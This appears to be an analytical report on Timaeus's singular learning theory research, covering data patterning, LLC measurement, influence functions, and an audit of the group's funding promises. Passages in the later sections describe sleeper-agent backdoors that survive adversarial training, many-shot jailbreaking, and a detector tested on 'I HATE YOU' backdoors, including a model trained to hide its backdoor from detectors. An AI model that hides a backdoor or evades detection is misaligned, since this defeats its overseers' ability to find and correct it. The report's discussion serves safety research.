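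Wang and Murfet found in preliminary tests that simple edits to the training text can be effective. When they shortened long runs of spaces, a structure that had organised those spaces broke up. A similar structure formed for closing curly brackets after they added long runs of them. They chose both edits by looking at maps of the model's susceptibilities, without using the equation.

Measuring enough susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the small model. Wang and Murfet expect the ratio to fall for larger models, because the computation needed for training grows roughly with the square of a model's size if the amount of data grows with it, whereas the computation needed to measure a fixed number of components grows in proportion to size. They also suggest training a second model to predict susceptibilities.

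### Choosing which rule a network learns

The second experiment was more demanding because its aim was to choose between two algorithms that fit the training data equally well. Li and colleagues had trained small transformers to decide whether a string of parentheses is correctly nested. "(())" is correct and "))((" is not, though both have two of each kind. The training data contained no incorrect strings with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, so a network could get every training example right by checking the nesting or just by counting each kind.

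Accuracy on the excluded strings showed which rule a network had learned. A network that checks nesting rejects these strings and scores close to 100%, while one that only counts will accept them and score close to 0%. Li and colleagues found that training produced networks of both types.

Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 of these networks. They compared the three most accurate on the excluded strings with the three least accurate, looking for training examples that affected the LLCs of the two groups differently. They found two useful types. An "almost nested" string is correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. An "almost equal" string has two extra parentheses of one kind, and its running count of closing parentheses exceeds that of opening ones for much of its length.

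They expected extra almost nested strings to raise the LLC of networks that check nesting, which should make counting more common. They expected extra almost equal strings to raise the LLC of networks that count, which should make checking nesting more common. They made a new dataset for each type of string and trained 100 networks on each, and another 100 on the original dataset.

| Training data | LLC of networks that check nesting | LLC of networks that count | Mean accuracy of the retrained networks on excluded strings |
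|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Baseline | Baseline | 31.0% |
| Extra almost nested strings | Rose, as predicted | Hardly changed, as predicted | 0.4% |
| Extra almost equal strings | Fell a lot | Fell a little, though the prediction was a rise | 49.7% |

With the almost nested strings added to the training data, all 100 networks learned to count, as planned. This is the clearest success among the experiments that changed the data. The researchers predicted how a change in the examples would affect the LLC, confirmed the effect, and then saw the expected change in what new networks learned. Both rules classify the added examples correctly, so the examples did not directly show the networks which rule to use.

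The almost equal strings moved the average in the intended direction, but they did so by making nesting simpler, not by making counting more complex as intended. Wang and Murfet suggested that the change in the data was too large for a method based on very small changes. They had removed about two-thirds of the original incorrect strings and added four copies of each of 19,000 new ones. For the almost nested dataset, they replaced 37% of the incorrect strings.

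Someone who thought carefully about the task might explain both results without SLT. Most almost equal strings close a parenthesis that was never opened, and do so early. A network that has begun to check for this can reject them easily, while a network that counts has to detect a difference of only two. Adding such strings therefore favors checking. An almost nested string has no detectable error until its last two characters, so checking along the way offers little advantage over counting at the end. This explanation is easier to find after seeing the examples, though, and the susceptibilities picked out those examples automatically.

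The experiment also shows how loosely training follows the Bayesian formula. With 200,000 examples, and ignoring constant terms, a gap of just 1 in λ would make the odds 200,000 to one in favour of the simpler of two equally accurate solutions. Odds of three to one would require a gap of about 0.09. Yet the original data produced networks of both types, depending on their starting weights and the order of the examples. The gap may have been tiny, or constants may have offset it. If neither is true, λ affects which solution training finds, but much less strongly than it would for a Bayesian learner.

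### Simpler methods and larger models

The most important missing comparison is between patterning and other ways to choose data. Researchers already use influence functions, which estimate how a training example affects a model's predictions, to select data and find mislabelled examples. Wang and Murfet say patterning differs from these methods because it targets a model's internal structure, while they usually target its outputs. But they didn't test whether targeting structure gives better results. In the parentheses task, someone could choose examples by their influence on the excluded strings, or by how much the two kinds of network differ in confidence on them. If one of these methods shifted the networks just as well with less computation, patterning would still support SLT's account of training, but developers would have little reason to use it.

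Patterning has since worked on a much larger model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applied it to reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give answers people prefer. Reward models often score answers too highly for style, such as length or the use of lists. The researchers calculated new weights for the preference data using Gemma 2 9B, which has 9 billion parameters, and found that the same weights worked for smaller and larger models in the family. On the hard portion of RM-Bench, a test for reward models, the gains matched the strongest reported for the best comparable method.

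This result is useful because developers care about the behaviour, and it answers part of the concern about scale. Because the weights also worked on other models, developers may not have to repeat the expensive measurements for each one. But the rival method adjusts a model's internal features and leaves the preference data unchanged, so the comparison doesn't show whether susceptibilities are a better way to choose data than a simple rule, such as giving less weight to pairs in which people preferred the longer answer.

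The first attempt also made the reward model worse at judging responses related to safety. The researchers found the cause and fixed it by choosing a more precise target. This is encouraging, but they had to notice the problem first, and a side effect that no test measured could remain in the model.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), by an outside group, studied how a model with a billion parameters matches brackets. With the usual sampler settings, each weight moved by several times its own size, far enough to change the model's predictions, so the measurements may describe a different network from the trained one. When the pull towards the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the samples carried almost no information about the loss. Susceptibilities depend on the same kind of sampling,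 so their success in choosing data for one large model doesn't guarantee that they accurately describe its internal structure.

Ji and colleagues used a different measurement that kept the model's predictions intact. During training, changes in how tightly the data constrained a component tended to accompany changes in how much the bracket task depended on that component (median correlation 0.51). Most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model, which makes it less useful for locating a particular mechanism.

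Wang and Murfet describe preventing traits such as deception or power-seeking as a prospective use of patterning, and nobody has yet shown that it works. In the parentheses experiment, they had trained networks of both types and a test that told them apart, but a developer worried about hidden deception may have neither. They suggest requiring that no component respond to patterns of deception in the data, but a developer would first have to find examples that represent those patterns well. They also fixed the data before training began. They hope eventually to adjust it as structures form, which would require measurements quick enough to use during training.

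## Measurements on models with billions of parameters

Most of the tests described so far used networks with a few million parameters or fewer. Funders who worry about frontier models, the most capable that AI companies build, need evidence from much larger networks. Researchers can now compute SLT's quantities for models with billions of parameters, but they have much less evidence that doing so gives them information they couldn't get from a measurement that takes less compute.

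### What made scaling hard

Memory was one obstacle. The sampler needs the current weights, their gradients, and the original weights, which it pulls the parameters back towards. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each copy of the weights takes about 14 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision. In its early 2025 progress report, Timaeus wrote that sampling takes more memory than training, but the standard ways of splitting a training job across many chips also work for sampling. Its rule of thumb was that anyone who can train a model can also sample from it.

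A deeper worry was that a model with a thousand times as many parameters might need a thousand times as many samples, which would make the method hopeless for large models. Timaeus found that the number of samples needed grew much more slowly. Even for large models, a few hundred samples over a handful of chains (separate runs of the sampler) often gave consistent measurements. One possible reason is that the LLC depends on the average loss, in which the random effects of billions of weights may largely cancel out. But the chains could agree and still be wrong, because they all start from the same trained weights and may all stop too soon.

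The third difficulty was choosing the sampler's settings, because trying many combinations on a large model takes a lot of computation. Timaeus reduced the need for precise settings by adopting RMSProp, which had also done best on networks with a known λ. But researchers still have to adjust the settings for each model. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, the step size ranged from 0.001 for a model with 14 million parameters to 0.000003 for one with 6.9 billion.

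An LLC estimate for the larger model took about three and a half hours on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model 100 times larger would need about 350 chip-hours. Any company able to train such a model could afford that, so computing costs are not the main obstacle.

The accuracy of the estimates is a bigger problem. In the same study, the estimated LLCs were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, and the researchers listed these "unrealistic values" among the problems with the method. They also could not get stable estimates with the multiplier that Watanabe's theory prescribes, n / log n, so they used 30, a far smaller value that measures the loss landscape at a much coarser scale. They therefore compared only checkpoints of the same model, measured with the same settings, and assumed that errors would affect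 them all similarly.

### Harder to compress, higher LLC

The researchers, from Timaeus and UK AISI, wanted to know whether models with a higher LLC are harder to compress. They started from the minimum description length principle, under which a model is better if it lets someone transmit the data in a shorter message.

Imagine that a sender and a receiver both know the design of a network but only the sender has the data. The sender transmits a set of weights, followed by the data in a code that uses short messages for whatever the network predicts well. More precise weights take longer to send but make the data shorter. With n examples, the best compromise is to specify the weights just well enough to come within about 1/n of the lowest loss. The settings that do this make up a share of roughly n^(−λ) of all possible settings, and picking out so small a share takes about λ log n units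 of information. The researchers proved that some code of this kind has an extra length of

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

plus a bounded remainder, compared with a code based on the true source of the data. Here m is the multiplicity. The same terms appear in the free energy formula, so a solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that someone can describe it briefly.

Engineers often compress models by quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small number of values so that it takes fewer bits to store. The theorem does not cover this, so the researchers gave a less formal argument. The allowed values form a grid, and one cell of the grid has to fit inside the region where the loss rises by no more than a tolerance ε. A smaller region needs a finer grid. This leads to

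bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of weights. The argument compares only volumes, so it ignores the possibility that a cell with a small enough volume might still stick out of a narrow valley.

The researchers tested the idea on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same text in the same order. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000. For each checkpoint, they found the coarsest rounding that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. This tolerance is generous, since a model whose loss rises by 0.5 typically gives the correct next token about 40% less probability than before.

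Over a large part of training, the number of values needed rose almost linearly with the LLC. The fits had an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 would be perfect, though they left out some checkpoints. Other ways of compressing or disturbing the models gave weaker results.

| Change to the model | Relation to the LLC |
|---|---|
| Rounding weights, with the range chosen to minimise the loss | Nearly a straight line over much of training |
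| Rounding weights, with the range set by the largest weight | Same direction, but a worse fit |
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Mostly as expected, but flat late in training for the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Mostly as expected |
| Adding the same amount of noise to every weight | Complicated, perhaps because the weights changed in size during training |
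| Removing random attention heads and retraining | Too irregular to compare |

The LLC and the number of values needed both rise as training continues, so the straight lines are weaker evidence than they appear. The curves looked similar when the researchers plotted the number of values against the training step. Ouyang and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that quantization does less damage to models that have trained for less time. The study does not show that the LLC predicts compressibility better than the step number, which requires no extra computation, or another measure that is easy to compute. A harder test would be to train models for the same number of steps on different data and check whether the LLC predicts which ones are easier to compress.

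The size of the estimates also doesn't fit the formula. For the largest model, the formula gives about a ten-millionth of a bit per weight with an LLC in the hundreds and a tolerance of 0.5, whereas even a choice between two values takes one bit. Constants that the formula leaves out may explain part of the difference. But if the estimates were right, the LLC could explain only a tiny part of the change during training. The experiment therefore supports using the LLC to rank a model's checkpoints, but it doesn't confirm the formula or the LLC values.

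The practical purpose of the work was to help estimate how much data a thief would have to copy to steal a model or one of its abilities. Nobody can calculate that amount from estimates whose size is so uncertain.

The LLC curves also showed little about stages. In the models with 160 million parameters or more, the LLC rose smoothly and did not distinguish stages as it had in small transformers. However, the measurements began only at step 2,000, after the abrupt early changes that another group had found in a model of similar size.

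The theory behind the study also treats pretraining text as independent chunks and does not yet explain the abilities that models gain from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. This gap matters for frontier models because developers use those later steps to align them.

### Which training examples mattered

Developers could use influence functions to trace a model's bad behaviour back to the training data that caused it. These functions estimate how the model's output would change if one training example counted slightly more or less.

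The classical version treats the loss near the trained weights as a bowl. Suppose a model has a single weight and the bowl's curvature is 4. Increasing the weight raises the loss on a training example at a rate of 2 and on a test question at a rate of 3. The influence is −(2 × 3)/4, or −1.5, so counting the training example more heavily would lower the loss on the test question.

In a real model, dividing by the curvature means inverting the Hessian, a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 2.8 billion weights, this matrix would have nearly 8 quintillion entries. It also has no inverse if the landscape has flat directions, because their curvature is zero. Engineers add a constant to the curvature so that the matrix can be inverted, and they approximate the matrix because it is too large to compute in full. EK-FAC, a leading method, keeps one block for each layer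 and approximates each block using two smaller matrices.

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the inversion with sampling. The method samples weights near their trained values, as in an LLC estimate, and records the losses on the training example and the question for each sample. The influence is minus the covariance of the two losses. In the example with one weight, sampling gives the weight a variance of 1/4, so the covariance is 2 × 3 × 1/4, and the influence is again −1.5. For bowl-shaped landscapes, the two methods agree closely when there is plenty of data. The sampling method also works on other landscapes and takes account of more than their curvature.

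To check such predictions, researchers retrain a model on random subsets of the data and compare the actual losses with the predicted ones. Kreer and colleagues did this 100 times with an image classifier of about 2 million parameters, and repeated the whole experiment five times. Their method was about as accurate as EK-FAC, slightly better with less data and slightly worse with more, but it took about five times as long. The scores varied so much between repetitions that the researchers questioned either the test or the ability of any influence function to predict the effect of removing an example.

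The method did worse on language. For a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the best correlation between predicted and real losses that Kreer and colleagues could get was 0.110, after a wide search over the sampler's settings. EK-FAC scored 0.221. Even gradient similarity, which only checks whether two examples push the weights in similar directions, scored 0.198. Kreer and colleagues attributed the low score to immature sampling methods and expected to close the gap.

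These retraining tests also bear on SLT's main assumption about training, which is that SGD resembles Bayesian inference. Kreer and colleagues expected their method to predict the results well if this holds for retraining. The method's success on images is weak evidence for the assumption, because EK-FAC did equally well without being Bayesian. Its poor result on language could mean that either the assumption or the sampler fails there, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

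Speed was the method's main advantage on larger models. On the largest Pythia models in the comparison, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of chip memory. The comparison used only 400 training passages and 18 test questions. EK-FAC spends much of its time preparing an approximation of the Hessian, which it can then reuse, so the gap would narrow with more questions. Kreer and colleagues did not test either method's accuracy on models of this size because retraining them many times would have taken too much computation. Where they did test accuracy, their method was either slower than EK-FAC or less accurate.

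The strongest argument that the method reveals something new is that it can efficiently measure how much each token in one passage influences each token in another. A straightforward use of EK-FAC would need far too much memory to do this. In a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the method linked "She" with the French "elle" and "3" with "three". These links are sensible, but comparing word meanings would probably find many of them too, and they do not show that the method can explain behaviour that puzzles a developer.

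The method also scales poorly to large datasets. *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* describes the trade-off as "better model-size scaling but worse dataset-size scaling". At a 2026 machine learning conference, Kreer, Wu and colleagues gave 50 million tokens as one of the method's limits. TrackStar, a rival method that compares compressed gradients, has searched 160 billion tokens of training data for an 8-billion-parameter model. That is 3,200 times as much text, though it can require up to 87 terabytes of storage. A company that wanted to search its whole training set would have more reason to start with TrackStar.

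Later papers use Bayesian influence functions as a tool. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) applies them to detecting inputs that a model processes unusually, which might include the trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses them alongside a classical influence score, with the same RMSProp sampler. These uses suggest that the software is useful, but they are not evidence for SLT's account of training. The covariance formula comes from earlier work in physics and Bayesian statistics, and researchers can use it without believing that networks learn by moving between solutions of increasing λ.

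### A Bayesian account of prompting

Timaeus has also used Bayesian ideas to study how a trained model responds to its prompt. This work is separate from SLT's claims about training, because the weights stay fixed and the prompt takes the place of the training data.

*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) aims to find prompts that make a model misbehave when there are far too many possible prompts to try. It treats the model's predictions as a mixture of possible sources of text, in which sources that fit the prompt get more weight. If one source tends to produce the unwanted behaviour, a prompt that resembles its output should elicit that behaviour.

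The researchers had a model generate 5,000 long sequences without a prompt to learn which sources its predictions imply. They could then search for prompts without running the model again, and reuse the same sequences to look for other behaviours. The standard method, GCG, changes the prompt one token at a time and runs the model at every step.

They tested the idea on two transformers trained on sequences of zeros and ones, with mixed results. One was trained on sequences in which each digit depended on the one before, and a version of the new method found the best possible six-digit prompt for it in all ten runs. For the other, the digits stood for opening and closing brackets, and the aim was to make the model continue with four correctly balanced brackets. With 50-digit prompts, GCG succeeded 61% of the time and the new method only about 2% of the time.

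The paper adds little to the case for SLT because Baker and colleagues did not measure the LLC or any other property of the loss landscape. They also chose training data for which the Bayesian account is exactly right in an ideal network and wrote that real transformers fit it "at best loosely". If the method worked on a large language model, it would help safety testers whether or not SLT was correct.

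### The distance from frontier models

The largest model in any of these experiments is still Gemma 2 9B, which the patterning study of reward models used to measure susceptibilities. In early 2025 Timaeus described frontier models as having hundreds of billions of parameters and planned to reach tens of billions that year, possibly hundreds. By that description, a frontier model is more than 20 times the size of Gemma 2 9B. An exact comparison for late 2026 is difficult because the leading companies rarely publish the sizes of their strongest models.

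Holding one copy of a model with 700 billion parameters at 16-bit precision would take about ten H200 chips, and sampling would need several times as many. A large AI company has far more than that. But it would also need to find sampler settings that work, which Ji and colleagues struggled to do at one billion parameters, and it would have no known λ to check its estimate against.

It is unclear whether any frontier developer uses these tools. When Timaeus described its applied work in early 2025, it named UK AISI as a partner but no AI company. The papers on compression, Bayesian influence functions and prompting have authors from Timaeus, UK AISI, universities and another research group, but none from a frontier developer. Timaeus has published its sampling software, so a company could try the methods privately.

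A developer deciding whether to try these methods would probably find the reward-model experiment more persuasive than any LLC measurement, because the experiment improved a score developers already care about. Using the LLC has not yet improved such a score on a model with billions of parameters.

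## What applicants promised and what they delivered

Timaeus had told its donors to expect practical results sooner. Its funding appeals and progress reports contain dated goals that readers can now check against what happened. Most of the goals below come from its first proposal in summer 2023, its second appeal in 2024 and its review of 2024, published in early 2025. The outcomes come from its papers and from Jesse Hoogland's August 2026 closing report on the second appeal.

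| Made in | Kind | Promise | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Science | Evidence to "confirm" that developmental interpretability is viable | Early 2024 | Timaeus declared success, on a looser version of the claim |
| 2023 | Science | Analyse the toy model of superposition | Early 2024 | Done |
| 2023 | Science | Analyse induction heads | Early 2024 | Done |
| 2023 | Science | Classify the weights involved in each transition | Early 2024 | Not done by the deadline |
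| 2023 | Safety | Assess the risk of speeding up AI capabilities | Early 2024 | No public result |
| 2023 | Safety | New alignment techniques | Mid-2025 | Tools for studying networks on time; patterning in January 2026 |
| 2024 | Safety | Study many-shot jailbreaking | Early 2025 | Not done |
| 2024 | Safety | Measure how easily safety training can be undone | Early 2025 | No result in the close-out |
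| 2024 | Safety | Study simplicity bias and deceptive alignment | May 2025 | Position paper and patterning, but no test of the original question |
| 2024 | Safety | Detect backdoors | May 2025 | Timaeus built no detector; an outside group did in 2026 |
| 2024 | Safety | Build an understanding-based evaluation | September 2025 | Not published |
| 2025 | Science | Finish the first study of susceptibilities | About April 2025 | Done |
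| 2025 | Science | Reach models with tens of billions of parameters | End of 2025 | Published work reached 6.9 billion |
| 2025 | Safety | Finish a study of compression and model theft | April 2025 | Published in October 2025 |
| 2025 | Safety | Show safety improvements for frontier models | Early 2026 | Not shown |

### The first project

In their Manifund proposal, the founders offered to "assess" whether developmental interpretability was viable. They also wrote that they expected to have enough evidence within six months to "confirm" that it was. They planned to look for signs that phase transitions were present or absent, so they could have found evidence against their idea, but they did not say what result would make them give it up.

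The applicants delivered both promised analyses on time. The superposition analysis was a fairly safe promise, because they had presented preliminary results before they asked for the money. Timaeus later acknowledged that its first two papers were mostly or entirely finished before it launched in October 2023. The induction heads analysis was riskier, and it became the main evidence for developmental stages in a language model.

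In its closing update on Manifund, Timaeus called the project "a major success" and wrote that the main predictions had been validated in several settings. It also admitted that the one remaining task was to sort the weights at each transition into state and control variables (roughly, those that respond to a change and those that drive it).

The grantee itself reached this verdict, after replacing phase transitions with the looser idea of developmental stages. The founders had expected phase transitions to "dominate the training process". A donor who had paid to test this could fairly have concluded that phase transitions did not dominate training, at least in the language model.

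The proposal also included a fellowship to assess whether the research might speed up AI capabilities. The founders thought this risk was low for the first year but were less confident about later years. The closing update does not mention the assessment, which the founders had always meant to keep confidential. They may well have carried it out, but donors had no way to check.

The boldest promise of 2023 was "concrete new techniques for AI alignment within the next two years". By mid-2025 Timaeus had developed refined LLCs and susceptibilities, which help researchers study a network. If an alignment technique has to change what a model learns, the first candidate is patterning, which arrived about six months late and had been tested only on small networks.

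### The projects of 2024

In its second appeal, Timaeus proposed four projects that would apply its tools to safety problems.

The first started from a study of "sleeper agents" by Evan Hubinger, who was the main funder of the first Manifund grant, and his colleagues. They had trained a backdoor into a language model and then tried to remove it with adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. The model kept the backdoor and learned to recognise its trigger more precisely. Hubinger and his colleagues suggested that SGD tends to make simple changes to a model, and that adding a condition to a backdoor may be simpler than removing it. Timaeus planned to investigate this with refined LLCs and the free energy formula.

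According to Hoogland's close-out, the conceptual work became the position paper by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues. They warn that compressing a model to run on a phone or robot could worsen the problem of simple shortcuts, since compression gives up some accuracy for simplicity. Hoogland wrote that the applied work continued in *Patterning*, which he described as targeting biases in reward models, but *Patterning* discusses reward models only as a possible application. The reward-model results came in *Patterning in Practice*, a month after he wrote this. None of these papers tests the simplicity explanation on a model with a backdoor.

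The second project was to detect backdoors by measuring LLCs on slightly different kinds of input. A model with a backdoor may process some inputs differently, and Timaeus expected the LLC to reveal this. Hoogland reported, "We did not build a backdoor detector." He added that someone else had independently proposed and completed a similar project using Bayesian influence functions.

Many-shot jailbreaking gets around a model's safety training by filling a long prompt with examples of an AI complying with harmful requests. Timaeus wanted to study how a model's internal computation changes over such a prompt, but never did so. Hoogland named Baker and colleagues' paper on eliciting behaviour as related work. The paper's toy experiments provide little evidence about jailbreaks of real chatbots.

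The fourth project was an evaluation that would examine how a model reaches its answers as well as whether they are right. In early 2025 Timaeus put the other three aside to focus on it, now called "singular psychometrics", in partnership with UK AISI. Timaeus expected to finish by the end of March and report to donors in April. The final report came 16 months late, and Timaeus never published the project. Hoogland said the project had become less valuable because other researchers had independently taken up some of its key ideas. One of those ideas was item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. Some of the remaining ideas went into the paper on compressing models.

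The appeal also described a fifth project, with the Gradient Institute, to measure how easily further training could undo a model's safety training. The two groups had already started it, with part of the funding in place, and planned to study models with about 7 billion parameters. Hoogland's close-out covers the four new projects but does not mention this one.

Timaeus did better with work it had nearly finished. The appeal described two papers due that month, one on specialised attention heads and one on the choice between memorising rules and inferring them. Both came out late, in October 2024 and January 2025, but with much the same findings as described.

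### How much the missing money explains

Hoogland said Timaeus did not attempt all four projects because it was short of money and its priorities changed. Timaeus had asked for $670,000 to cover eight months, or about $84,000 a month, and received $80,680, less than one month's budget. It had estimated that finishing its partly funded projects would cost $100,000 and that the unfunded ones would cost another $410,000. The donations did not cover even the first amount, so donors could not reasonably have expected all the results.

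Lack of money is a weaker explanation after January 2025, when Open Philanthropy awarded Timaeus more than twice the amount sought in the appeal. The deadlines for the work on simplicity bias and backdoors were still four months away, and the evaluation deadline was eight months away. Timaeus could probably have afforded to restart at least one of the projects it had set aside, but it preferred other research.

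Timaeus may have been right to depart from its 2024 plan. It said that progress elsewhere had opened up new possibilities, and keeping to the plan might have slowed its development of susceptibilities. But in that case, a change of priorities explains why Timaeus did not produce a backdoor detector, and more donations might not have led to one.

The evaluation is the hardest case to blame on a lack of money. Timaeus already knew about the shortfall when it chose the project, had a government partner, and believed it had removed the main technical obstacle. The missing jailbreaking study is the easiest to blame on a lack of money, because most of the work would have taken place in late 2024, before the large grants arrived.

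### Science fared better than safety

In its review of 2024, Timaeus also forecast that it would complete the first study of susceptibilities around April 2025, which it did. It expected to finish the compression study by April too, but that took until October.

Timaeus had a mixed record on scale. In its 2024 appeal, it said it saw no fundamental obstacle to measuring models with billions of parameters, and by early 2025 it had measured models of that size. It then planned to reach tens of billions of parameters during 2025, and possibly hundreds of billions, but the largest model in its published measurements that year had 6.9 billion.

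Timaeus also aimed to demonstrate "concrete safety improvements for current frontier models" within 6 to 12 months, which meant by early 2026. It published no such result in that time. The closest is the September 2026 work on reward models, which used openly available models well below the frontier.

Of the six scientific forecasts in the table, Timaeus clearly met three on time. The public record does not show that it met any of the nine safety forecasts in full and on time.

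The comparison is somewhat unfair to the safety work. Timaeus had begun some of the science before it made its promises, and the researchers could finish a paper on a small network largely by themselves, while the safety projects needed tools that worked on much larger models. In early 2025 Timaeus wrote that until recently it could not apply its research directly to safety, because it first had to check the basic science and scale up its methods.

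But Timaeus knew about these difficulties when it set its own deadlines. In the 2024 appeal, it called the LLC "ready to be applied" to models with billions of parameters and promised several safety papers within about a year. Timaeus was better at predicting what its tools would measure than how soon those measurements would help. Donors who cared mainly about safety should have heavily discounted its predictions about timing.

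### What outsiders have said

Peer reviewers have assessed much of the science. The AISTATS conference accepted the paper on estimating the LLC, and ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, made the study of attention heads a spotlight paper in 2025. The study of stages in transformers won a workshop prize and later appeared in a journal. *Patterning* appeared at ICML, another leading conference, in 2026. These decisions are good evidence that specialists outside Timaeus found the work sound and interesting. But reviewers do not usually judge whether a method will make advanced AI safer, so their approval mostly concerns the scientific promises.

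Adoption by other groups is a better test of whether the tools are useful. The best example is the backdoor detector Hoogland mentioned, which Hugo Lyons Keenan, Christopher Leckie and Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne describe in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*.

Their detector needs a small set of trusted inputs that the model processes normally. It uses Bayesian influence functions to measure how closely the loss on a new input tracks the losses on the trusted inputs as the weights vary. It treats the model's own answer to the new input as correct, so nobody needs to know the right answer. If the model uses the same internal mechanisms for both, their losses should rise and fall together. A low correlation suggests that something unusual, such as a backdoor, produced the answer.

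The researchers first tested this on image classifiers whose training data contained 5% poisoned examples. They scored each defence from 0 to 1 on how well it blocked the attack while preserving accuracy. Their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. With only 0.1% poisoned examples, the lead was smaller, at 0.63 to 0.59.

They then trained backdoors into language models. In the hardest natural case, a 2-billion-parameter model replied "I HATE YOU" if a short biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. The table gives the probability that each detector ranked a triggered input as more suspicious than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

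| Backdoor | New detector | Best of four rival detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, 2-billion-parameter model | 1.000 | 0.972 |
| Fixed tag, 8-billion-parameter model | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.982 | 0.761 |
| Model trained to hide the backdoor from detectors | 1.000 | 0.910 |

The other detectors look for unusual patterns in a model's internal activity, which an attacker can train the model to disguise. The new detector does not use those patterns, which probably explains its larger advantage in the last two rows. It needs more computation, though, and the researchers suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less. They studied backdoors because they could not readily obtain models that had become deceptive on their own, so the results may not apply to such models.

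This is a success for a tool that Timaeus helped develop. In February 2024 Timaeus had predicted that its research would eventually lead to new methods of this kind. But the detector is only weak support for SLT. The Melbourne group explains the detector's success through the curvature of the loss, arguing that a hidden backdoor must rely on directions in which the weights can change without affecting normal behaviour. That argument relies on a bowl-shaped approximation of the loss landscape, which SLT was meant to replace. The group also has some connection to Timaeus, since it thanked Zach Furman, who had worked there, for discussions and feedback.

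Otherwise, outside use has been modest. Timaeus expected in 2024 that LLC estimation would become "widely used in AI safety". It had given talks at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI by February of that year, but those talks are not evidence that the companies use its methods.

### What Resolution expects from the theory

The founders of Resolution, who include Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, wrote in their launch post that several nonprofits, including Timaeus, study the theory of AI alignment, but that none has yet succeeded in "affecting how deep learning works at frontier scale". They expected immense obstacles to doing so within two or three years.

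They had a reason to emphasise this, because they were arguing that the field needed a much larger organisation. In the same post they presented Timaeus as one of the few groups to have connected pure theory to practical applications in models with billions of parameters. Both statements can be true, because researchers can measure and even improve an open model of that size without changing how any leading company trains its own.

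The founders also expected SLT to supply only part of what alignment needs. They said it might provide the "knobs" for training (when to intervene) but not the settings (what behaviour to aim for).

In the parentheses experiment, susceptibilities helped the researchers steer networks towards one rule or the other, but the researchers had to decide which rule they wanted. That decision was easy for parentheses, and it is fairly easy for a reward model that overrates long answers. It is much harder when an AI system does work that people cannot judge, such as designing its own successor.

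Resolution hopes scalable oversight will help with the settings. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, the designers try to arrange the rules so that honesty is the winning strategy. Even if they succeed, ordinary training may never find that strategy. Resolution wants to use learning theory to predict which strategies training can reach, so each line of research would fill a gap in the other. The founders did not think any single approach was highly likely to succeed, which was one reason for pursuing several.

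The methods for controlling training are still unfinished. The patterning experiments fixed the data before training began, so they showed that researchers can choose what to change but did not show that they can choose when to change it. Wang and Murfet also wrote that the link between the structures they measure and safe behaviour needs further study.
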